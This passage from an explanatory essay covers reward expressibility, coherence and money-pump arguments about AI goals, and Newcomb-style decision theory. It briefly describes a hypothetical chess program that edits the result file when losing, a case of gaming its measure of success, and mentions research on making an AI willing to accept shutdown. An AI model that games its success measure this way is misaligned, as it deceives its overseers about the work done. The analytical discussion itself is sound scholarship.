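while playing sharp with both colours earns $w_1+b_1$ and playing safe with both earns $w_2+b_2$. Each pair of policies has the same combined total, $w_1+w_2+b_1+b_2$. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible amount $M$, the two unacceptable ones must also earn $2M$ between them. Neither can earn more than $M$, so both earn exactly $M$. No set of rewards makes only the acceptable policies best.

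In terms of the further condition, a safe game as Black is the better continuation after a sharp game as White, and the worse one after a safe game as White. The coach can solve the problem by rewarding the program for switching, provided the state records how it played its previous game. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later showed how to enlarge the state in this way. The example therefore counts against rewards that use too limited a description of the state, but not against reward in general.

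*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why Markov rewards can't express some other simple tasks. Under a Markov reward, each state has a set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from those sets is optimal. If walking north everywhere and walking east everywhere are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between them, so no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction". A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three are best actions, always choosing rock is optimal too.

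Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in a state the system never reaches. No reward can distinguish them, because they always produce the same results. Bowling and colleagues reply that a preference between them isn't a goal as they define it. That is reasonable if only outcomes matter, but a designer may well care how a machine would have acted in an emergency that never came.

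Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Random sets are a weak guide to what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real designer would face an inexpressible task. They also give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. The designer needs to know the environment, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments but require a different reward in each.

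A designer who wants a particular policy can always write a reward for it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) assign a reward of 1 to the action that the policy would take and −1 to any other. For chess, the designer would have to know the right move in every position, which is what the program was supposed to work out. For richer preferences, they find that summed reward may not be enough and that the system may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

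These theorems leave open whether their conditions are requirements of rationality or only limits of the method. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose outcomes can't be compared or put on a common scale. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considers rewards with several components, which can express more tasks than a single number can. But according to Bowling and colleagues, the extra tasks violate at least one of the conditions.

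### Success as a formula, and what to remember

A designer can also define success with a logical formula that is true or false of a whole history. Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify how programs should behave over time, has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express "always go north, or always go east", which no Markov reward can express. It can also express "eventually give checkmate, and never write to the result file". Abel and colleagues mention several ways to train systems on such tasks, including reward machines, which track progress through a task and give rewards accordingly.

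A formula needs no exchange rates if some action is sure to make it true. When the results are uncertain, the natural step is to maximise the probability that the formula is true. This is the same as using a utility function that gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so all failures are equally bad, just as a draw is no better than a loss in a game one must win. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a program that is certain it can give checkmate next year scores just as well if it waits.

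Enlarged states and reward machines work only if someone has decided what the system should track. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constructing a useful state is part of intelligent behaviour, and that reward maximisation alone doesn't account for it. They mean actions that organise the surroundings, such as tidying a desk before work or writing an address in a notebook. Expert Tetris players, for example, rotate pieces rapidly on the screen even though they could do it in their heads.

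Such actions earn no reward directly. Standard learning methods treat whatever the current state leaves out as noise, so a system may need a lot of luck to discover that note-taking pays. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that it may raise reward in the end, but deny that maximising reward is what drives it. They propose an additional drive towards a good fit between the system and its surroundings. (They call this drive coherence, a word that usually means consistency of choices in discussions of rational agents.)

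The paper describes its argument as philosophical and conceptual, and leaves most of the technical development for later. The argument is more about how a system learns than about what should count as success. A planner that could predict it would forget the address of its destination would write it down in order to arrive, without needing a second principle.

### Vague and contradictory goals

Suppose an owner tells a robot to paint everything in a house red and to paint everything in the house blue. If the robot treats the instruction as a formula, no possible history makes it true. Every action then has no chance of success, so the measure gives the robot no basis for choosing among them. It might take the first action on its list, or stand still. If the robot uses a score instead, the result depends on how the designer combines the two demands. If the score is the sum of the red and blue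 shares of the house, any house fully painted in those colors scores 1. If the score is the product of the shares, the best house is half red and half blue, and scores 1/4.

Some people define a system's goals as the outcomes it tends to bring about. By this definition, no system can have a contradictory goal, because nothing can bring about a contradiction. A machine that makes paperclips on some days and destroys them on others would just have a complicated goal that depends on the date. But volcanoes and protons would also have goals by this definition, since they bring about outcomes too.

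Changing the circumstances gives a better test. Imagine two machines that paint things blue, and a button that alters people's brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other keeps painting. If the first machine keeps adapting in this way, it makes sense to say that its goal is for things to look blue to people. There is less reason to say the second machine has any goal, since "it paints things blue" already predicts what it does. Neither description would help the owner of the confused robot, who needs to know before the robot starts what it will do.

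A vague instruction can still be useful, because a system can treat it as uncertainty about which measure applies. Suppose a team captain tells the chess program to "get a result", and the program thinks it equally likely that the team needs a win or that a draw is enough. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0 in either case, a draw is worth 0 when the team needs a win and 1 when a draw is enough, which averages 0.5. The program therefore plays the safe line, for an expected value of 0.525. If it could ask the captain first, it would play the sharp line when the team needs a win, for 0.42, and the safe line when a draw is enough, for 0.95. These average 0.685, so the captain's answer is worth 0.16.

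This works only if the program's measure of success refers to what the captain meant. Critics of arguments about AI risk argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous couldn't take "make humans happy" as an order to drug everybody, since it would understand that people object to this. Their opponents reply that a system can understand what a speaker meant without pursuing it. Its actions depend on the measure it already has, and somebody has to make that measure refer to the speaker's intentions.

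The reply is most convincing for a system whose designers wrote its utility function by hand, and it doesn't directly apply to large language models, which learn from text. The two sides also use "goal" differently. Some think a goal includes all the detail about what happiness is, while others think it can leave that detail for the system to investigate or for people to supply. An open goal can guide a system if the system could learn something that would change how it scores its options. If no answer from the captain could change the score of any move, asking is useless to the program, and the instruction doesn't help it choose a move.

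## Whether intelligence requires a consistent measure of success

Suppose nobody gives a system a definition of winning. A well-known argument in AI safety concludes that, if the system is capable enough, it will behave as if it had one anyway. The argument goes:

1. If no single utility function could explain an agent's choices, a series of offers can lead it into a certain loss of something it values.
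2. Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it. People usually call it a coherence argument.

### Paying to go in a circle

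Circular preferences are the easiest kind of inconsistency to exploit. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and will pay £1 for any swap to a topping they like better. They start with a mushroom slice and £10, pay to swap it for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom, and end up with a mushroom slice and £7. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses the same toppings, but its diner pays a penny for the first swap and nothing for the others, and still ends up worse off.

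No set of scores could describe this diner's preferences, because mushroom would have to score higher than itself. Any of the six strict rankings of the toppings would stop the pump, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. Circular preferences can do harm even without a swindler. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

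Foresight can defeat this money pump. Suppose the diner knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading. They can see that they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave them with mushroom and £7. They prefer pineapple and £9, which they can keep by refusing the second offer, so they buy one swap and stop. A more careful money-pump argument has to work against agents who know every offer in advance, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of such arguments in 2022.

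Inconsistent prices cause losses too. Arbital describes a hospital administrator who only wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If they buy a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child but turn down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, reversing those decisions would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. An administrator who has made every such improvement will behave as if a life had one consistent price, apart from purchases too large for the remaining budget. They may never have thought of a price, and may just have rearranged the budget until they couldn't save anyone else.

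### Four conditions and a theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that identifies exactly which preferences fit a utility function. It applies to preferences between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Each line of play in the chess program's forecast table is a lottery over a win, a draw and a loss. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

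1. *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, then for any $Z$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, it prefers $pX+(1-p)Z$ to $pY+(1-p)Z$.
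4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ exactly when $X$ has at least as high an expected utility as $Y$.

The diner violates transitivity. The team that capped its program's overall chance of losing violates independence. A program that would never give up a certain draw for a gamble, however small the risk of losing, violates continuity.

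When the conditions hold, the theorem describes an agent's choices very compactly. A program that distinguishes 100 outcomes has 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to determine its preference in every comparison. These numbers summarise preferences the agent already has. The choices of an agent that meets the conditions already maximise expected utility, so the agent can't improve them by deciding to maximise it.

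The theorem doesn't mention intelligence, trades or losses, or specify what counts as an outcome. Using it to make predictions about advanced AI requires a separate reason to expect that such systems will meet all four conditions.

### Options that an agent does not rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems people usually cite provides that reason. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it does not address losses.

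Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that White will win a game and also 60% confident that White won't. They might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if White wins and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if White doesn't, spending £1.20 to collect exactly £1. Avoiding this loss requires consistent probabilities, but it doesn't show that the person's preferences are consistent. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

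That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley focuses on completeness, partly because Gustafsson assumes it when arguing for the other three conditions.

An agent that must choose between two options can do so without ranking them, so its preferences need not be complete. Suppose the chess program's team has decided only that a draw is worth between 0.35 and 0.6, where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. If a draw is worth 0.35, the sharp line scores 0.455 and the safe line about 0.398. If it is worth 0.6, the sharp line scores 0.48 and the safe line 0.61. If the program prefers a line only when that line scores higher at every value in the range, it has no preference between these two.

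This differs from indifference, because an indifferent program would favour the sharp line after any small improvement to it. Suppose further analysis moves one percentage point of the sharp line's probability from loss to win. The improved line scores 0.465 when a draw is worth 0.35 and 0.49 when a draw is worth 0.6, so whether it beats the safe line still depends on the value of a draw. It beats the original sharp line whichever draw value is used.

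Incomplete preferences can still have an orderly structure. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard list of axioms gives an agent a set of expected utilities instead of one.

Call the improved sharp line $A$, the original sharp line $A^-$ and the safe line $B$. The program has prepared $A$ for a match. Its team offers to replace $A$ with $B$, and the program accepts, since it doesn't prefer $A$ to $B$. The team then offers to replace $B$ with $A^-$, and the program accepts again, since it doesn't prefer $B$ to $A^-$. The program has given up a percentage point of winning chances and gained nothing.

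This is a money pump against incomplete preferences, but the program's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up $A$, the program may keep $B$ but can't take $A^-$. The rule requires the program to remember what it has given up, but not to decide what a draw is worth.

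The rule never forces the agent to choose something it likes less than another available option, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later options. Suppose it gives up $A$ in order to choose later between $B$ and $C$. The rule would cause trouble if it ruled out $B$ for being worse than $A$ and left only $C$, which the agent likes even less than $B$. But then $C$ would also be worse than $A$, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept $A$. An agent that can't foresee the offers may still lose out, but one can blame that loss on ignorance rather than on incomplete preferences.

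*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this defence into theorems about agents that make a series of decisions. The idea extends to whole plans, so an agent won't continue with a plan if it could have chosen a better one at the start. Thornley proposes applying this by using unranked options to make an AI willing to let people shut it down.

### Whether planning fills the gaps

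John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued on both sides of this dispute. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he imagined an agent that has either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza and won't swap it for the other. He thought this agent was not necessarily exploitable, even though no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. He modelled it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function.

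Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw that claim. They argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. They expect systems with incomplete preferences to complete them through contracts or commitments.

*Why Not Subagents?* describes a two-member committee that accepts a trade only if both members prefer the new option, so either can veto it. Suppose two kinds of offer are equally likely. One is worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. With vetoes, the committee refuses every offer and each member gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept every offer, each gains an average of 1 per offer. The committee then behaves like a single agent whose utility is the sum of theirs.

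In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, which applies to one trade at a time. In the example, an agent that compares whole plans can collect the gain without completing its preferences. Both members prefer accepting every offer to refusing every offer, so the agent rules out refusing them all. It may still have no preference between accepting every offer, which gives each member 1, and accepting only the offers that favour the first member, which gives the first member 1.5 and the second −0.5.

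Once this agent picks a plan, however, an observer can describe its behaviour with a utility function. Accepting every offer is the best plan if the two members' utilities have equal weight. Accepting only the first kind of offer is best if the first member's utility has more than three times the weight of the second's. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected that the proposal effectively settles all the gaps in an agent's preferences at the first step, instead of preserving them.

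The critic has a point about any single plan. But the agent could choose one plan this season and a different one next season without changing its mind about anything. An observer could find weights that fit each season's choice afterwards, but couldn't have used them to predict it. Wentworth has also objected that small decision trees assume most other trades can't happen, and that Thornley's counterexamples depend on this assumption. It is less clear how well an agent could preserve its gaps when many offers are unexpected, because the proof that an agent loses nothing by following Thornley's rule assumes it knows the offers in advance.

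Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, side with Thornley and argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a limited task but don't fit one utility function overall. Bales is less sure, and suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the purpose is only to model how a system behaves.

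### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, attacked the argument from the opposite direction. Even if a system must act as if maximising expected utility, he argued, this reveals nothing about what it will do. Take any agent at all, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the agent would take action }a\text{ after }h,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

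Under this function, the agent scores 1 at every step for doing what it was going to do anyway, and no other behaviour could score higher. A chess program that resigns every game on its first move maximises the function, and so does a robot that twitches at random.

The diner with circular preferences also passes. Perhaps they value pineapple at noon, onion at five past and mushroom at ten past, and think this sequence is well worth £3. People often have preferences like this. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started, but they may have wanted a holiday.

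Shah argues that coherence alone gives us no reason to expect systems that pursue goals, though he doesn't deny that people may build them. A system can be coherent without having a goal in the ordinary sense. To expect goal pursuit, we must also assume that the system cares about some limited class of results. Training might make that true. If developers reward a system for later results, strategies that go in circles will tend to score badly, even if some strange preference over histories would justify them. But this is a prediction about how people train machines, and its plausibility doesn't come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

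Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's construction works but thinks it leaves out how inconsistency affects real systems. Even if a theorem rules out no behaviour, the pressure towards consistency can make some behaviours much more likely than others.

In Grace's main example, an assistant program is buying a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. Suppose its choices come from inner preferences for better memberships and for saving money, which it weighs differently in each comparison. Then its own preference for saving money gives it a reason to fix the inconsistency, even if an observer could explain the purchase by supposing that the program just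 likes agreeing to things.

The pressure can also come from designers who discard wasteful systems, or from competition with systems that waste less. Grace guesses that a system under such pressure will usually end up close to where it started, but with fewer conflicts. If it used to trade red balls for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. Since it no longer undoes its own work, it will push harder towards whatever it was pursuing.

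This is a good reply to the claim that coherence makes no difference to behaviour, but it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. Grace makes the same point and adds that the strength of the pressure is unknown. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent in well-documented ways. So the reply gives a reason to expect vague or conflicting goals to become sharper, but it doesn't explain why a system would have goals at all.

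### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell answer Shah with a small theorem. It concerns an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the result of each action is certain. Its measure of success assigns value only to the final state.

Suppose there are three states, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and the agent can move from any of them to any other at every step. Its policy is always to stay put. Could this be the best policy for some set of final values? If the agent starts in $X$, it finishes in $X$ although it could have finished in $Y$ or $Z$, so for the policy to be best,

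$$V(X)\ge V(Y)\quad\text{and}\quad V(X)\ge V(Z).$$

Starting from $Y$ gives $V(Y)\ge V(X)$, and starting from $Z$ gives $V(Z)\ge V(X)$, so all three values must be equal. But then every policy is optimal, including moving at random. No measure that distinguishes between the final states can explain why this agent stays where it is.

The general proof works backwards from the last step. If a policy sometimes chooses one state over another and sometimes makes the opposite choice at the same step, the two states must have equal value at that step. The final states the policy reaches from them must then be equally good. If a chain of these equalities links all the final states, the policy is best only under a measure that values them all the same. Otherwise, at least one other measure also makes the policy best.

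The result doesn't require exact optimality. If staying put always comes within 0.01 of the best achievable value, the three final values can't differ by more than 0.01.

The theorem assumes that nothing before the end has value. If the agent earned 1 point each time it stayed put, and the final states were worth 0, 0.5 and 0.9, it should never move, because it would lose at least 1 point by moving and gain at most 0.9. Suitable rewards along the way can make any policy the best one, as in Shah's construction. The theorem is informative about systems that act now to influence something later, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for a mate in six. Wentworth and Lorell think coherence arguments were always about such systems.

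The theorem shows that a demanding consistency requirement can exist without trades or swindlers. But the agent that stays put behaves exactly like the agent in *Why Subagents?* that keeps whatever pizza it has. If it really has no ranking of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, finishing in one of them isn't a loss by its own standard. The proof relies on the inference that if the agent chooses $X$ over $Y$, $X$ is at least as good, and Thornley rejects that inference. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty. If the agent can't see which state it is in, it may need to act to gather or store information, and the proof no longer works.

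### Whether capable systems would avoid the losses

Bales examines each step of the exploitation argument and finds a problem with each. The first step requires a money pump for every axiom, and nobody has constructed one for continuity. A program that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the program doesn't suffer a certain loss, even if its choices look foolish. Bales suggests that one could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

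The second step assumes that the effort people put into making AI capable will also make it impossible to exploit. Bales offers company boards as a counterexample. Suppose Alice ranks three plans $Z$, $X$, $Y$ from best to worst, Bob ranks them $X$, $Y$, $Z$, and Carol ranks them $Y$, $Z$, $X$. By two votes to one, their board prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$, and $Z$ to $X$, the same circle as the diner's. Yet many companies in fierce competition let their boards decide by majority vote. Either the circles rarely harm them or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

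The example shows that an organisation can succeed without being perfectly consistent. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because most of a board's rivals also decide by voting and so can be inconsistent too. Bales presents the example only as suggestive.

There are also more direct reasons to doubt that full consistency is worth having. An agent loses nothing to a money pump if nobody operates one. People can also exploit an AI by lying to it, threatening it or using better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Effort spent on consistency can't go toward other improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets.

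For an agent with a detailed picture of the world, choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires can also be too hard for any realistic computer. Arbital concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. But it argues that if a machine much more intelligent than any human wastes resources because avoiding the waste is too hard to calculate, humans probably won't be able to spot the waste either, so the machine will look coherent to them.

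A system could even have reason to preserve an inconsistency. Suppose the diner is an AI designing its own successor. To give the successor a consistent ranking, it has to reverse one of its three preferences, say the one for mushroom over onion. The successor will then pay to swap mushroom for onion, which its designer regards as paying for something worse.

On the last step, Bales objects, as Shah does, that the conclusion can't yield a useful prediction without limits on the utility functions an AI might have. Those limits could come from studying how people train such systems, or from an argument that simple utility functions are more likely.

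Bales still considers exploitation relevant. He thinks development probably pushes systems towards consistency, especially in situations they meet often and where someone might actually exploit them. Grace holds a similar position, but she expects this pressure to make goals more forceful, while Bales is more cautious about what can be inferred from it.

### The four versions of the question

Coherence arguments give no reason to think that a designer must write down a measure of success. If these arguments work, they do so through training, competition or a system's own attempts to reduce waste, and any of these could produce consistent behaviour that nobody specified.

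A system can behave consistently without representing a measure of success anywhere in its workings. The hospital administrator, for example, avoids every waste of life without ever putting a price on a life. Grace's argument does require something inside the system that can conflict, but competing preferences would be enough, and they needn't amount to a single measure.

If a measure of success can depend on whole histories, all behaviour fits one, so it is trivially true that an intelligent system's behaviour must. Much behaviour doesn't fit any measure that depends only on later results. A system that steers efficiently towards distant results will come closer to fitting one, and people have practical reasons to build such systems. But an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid guaranteed losses, at least when it can foresee what is coming. Experiments are needed to find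 out how closely existing language models fit a single measure.

These arguments have no bearing on whether the measure of success must be the one the designer intended, because a program that edits the result file can be as consistent as one that plays chess. Becoming more consistent could even take a system further from what its designer wanted. For example, a program that plays by the rules in most games but edits the file when it is losing could become more consistent by editing the file every time.

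## Choosing when others predict the choice

Suppose the chess program's opponent got a copy of the program last night, ran it on the position now on the board, and prepared for whichever line the copy chose. The program doesn't choose randomly, so it will choose the same line as the copy. Suppose also that the sharp line's score of 0.47 was an average of 0.60 against an opponent who hasn't prepared for it and 0.34 against one who has. The safe line scores 0.525 either way.

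The program could treat the opponent's preparation as fixed, since no move can undo it. If it expects to play safe, it infers that the opponent isn't ready for the sharp line, which is then worth 0.60, so it switches to sharp. But once it expects to play sharp, it infers that the opponent is ready and switches back. Alternatively, the program could let its estimate of the preparation depend on the move it is considering. It then expects a prepared opponent if it plays sharp, which scores 0.34, so it plays safe and has no reason to switch.

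Both methods use the same measure of success and the same facts about the opponent, but they differ in what they count as the result of an action. The expected-utility formula needs a probability for each outcome given each action, but it doesn't specify what to hold fixed when supposing an action. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) expect AI systems to face this problem often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

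### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

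Causal decision theory scores an action by what it would bring about. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Then

$$EU(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,q,\qquad EU(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000.$$

The agent's choice can't change what is in the box, so $q$ is the same in both formulas and taking both boxes is always 1,000 better.

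Evidential decision theory scores an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. If the predictor is right with probability $p$ whichever choice the agent makes, then

$$EU(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad EU(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)+1{,}000.$$

Taking one box scores higher when $p$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. At 99% accuracy, taking one box scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000.

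Evidential decision theory has trouble with a different case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A causal agent smokes, but an evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. Some evidentialists reply that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke has this evidence and learns nothing more by smoking.

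Causal theorists, for their part, need an answer for the chess program that keeps changing its mind. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that such an agent should revise its expectations until its options tie. If the program thinks it will play sharp with probability $s$, the lines tie when

$$0.34s+0.60(1-s)=0.525,$$

which makes $s$ about 0.29. But suppose the program then picks a line at those odds with a pseudorandom number generator, and the opponent's copy contains the same generator. The program will average about 0.47, when it could have had 0.525 by always playing safe.

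Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection using an old story about a man who flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death, whose appointment book already lists Aleppo. They calculate that a causal agent in the man's position would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave him a real 50% chance of surviving. He would refuse because, when he compares the cities, he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so believes he already has at least a 50% chance.

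### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which says that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed procedure and ask what would follow if that procedure gave each possible output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

Their simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional agent reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and each gets $1,000,000.

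The twins are like two calculators. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. In their notation, evidential, causal and functional decision theory all maximise expected utility using $P(a\hookrightarrow o;x)$, the probability of outcome $o$ in the hypothetical case where an agent who has observed $x$ takes action $a$. To construct that case, an evidential agent updates her beliefs as if she had learned that she takes action $a$. A causal agent changes only her action and its effects. A functional agent changes the output of her decision procedure and everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it.

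She therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has something like a working model of her. She also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't model her. An earlier argument of Yudkowsky's supports treating the two cases differently. A causal agent offered binding commitments in advance would gladly commit to taking one box, but not to giving up smoking.

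The theory gives stranger advice when the agent can see the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent and full, and the predictor filled the second one only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing this. Causal and evidential agents both take everything. A functional agent leaves the $1,000, because if her procedure took it, she would probably be looking at an empty box. (An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold here, since not seeing the million would let her take one box.)

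The agent also refuses to pay blackmailers who can predict her. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a program will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. If he wrongly predicts payment from a fraction $e$ of the agents who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000$e$ on average, which is less than $1,000 if $e$ is below 0.001.

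| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |
| Two full transparent boxes | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Blackmail by a good predictor | pay | pay | refuse |

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls such advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that if the blackmail has already arrived and paying $1 would save someone from ruin, it doesn't matter that people who refuse to pay rarely get blackmailed. A LessWrong reader answered that the person holding the letter can't assume the scene is real, because it might be a hypothetical case the blackmailer is considering before deciding whether to send anything. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely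 hypothetical.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with an average of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. The slogan that rationality is systematized winning generalizes this challenge. LessWrong's *Rationality is systematized winning* argues that it isn't rational to cling to a cherished way of thinking if it systematically gives poorer results than an alternative.

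The philosopher David Lewis favored taking both boxes. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get the million, because it was already missing when they chose. In his view, the predictor had reserved it for people who would irrationally take only one box.

Lewis hoped to show that even one-boxers must accept this reply. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will reward whichever choice evidential theory counts as irrational. If that were possible, evidentialists would also end up poor through no fault in their reasoning. But if the predictor credibly promises a million for a choice, making that choice is good news, so evidential theory counts it as rational. This makes the case inconsistent, and Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute was a standoff.

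His failed argument shows why the taunt seems so powerful. When people's beliefs match the real frequencies, the average winnings of those who make a choice equal that choice's evidential score. Anyone who ranks theories by average winnings has therefore adopted the evidential standard before comparing them.

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They imagine playing the game many times. A player's average depends on what she takes and also on how often the box is full, and the box is full much more often for one-boxers. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual sums, the averages are:

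| | Boxes that one-boxers face | Boxes that two-boxers face |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

Erica judges each player by the boxes that player would face, so she compares $990,000 with $11,000. Chloe thinks a fair comparison gives both players the same boxes, so she compares figures in the same column, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. They agree on all four numbers, but appealing to winning can't settle their disagreement, because someone must first decide which two numbers to compare.

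Chloe's rule also has problems. It counts a choice as irrational if the alternative would have done better in the circumstances that go with that choice. For the chess program with a well-prepared opponent, both lines are irrational by this rule. If the program plays the sharp line, the safe one would have scored more against an opponent prepared for sharp play. If it plays the safe line, it would have done better with the sharp one, which the opponent wasn't ready for. Gallow's Chloe eventually rejects the familiar versions of causal theory and settles on a new one, in which the sign of rationality is the wealth a choice creates over the long run, not the wealth the chooser ends up with.

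Evidentialists also have to explain why people who act against their theory sometimes end up richer. When both boxes are transparent, evidential theory favours taking the $1,000, yet those who leave it behind are usually richer. Erica's defence in a similar case is that somebody who sees a full container faces a different choice from somebody who sees an empty one. Chloe made a similar argument about the opaque box.

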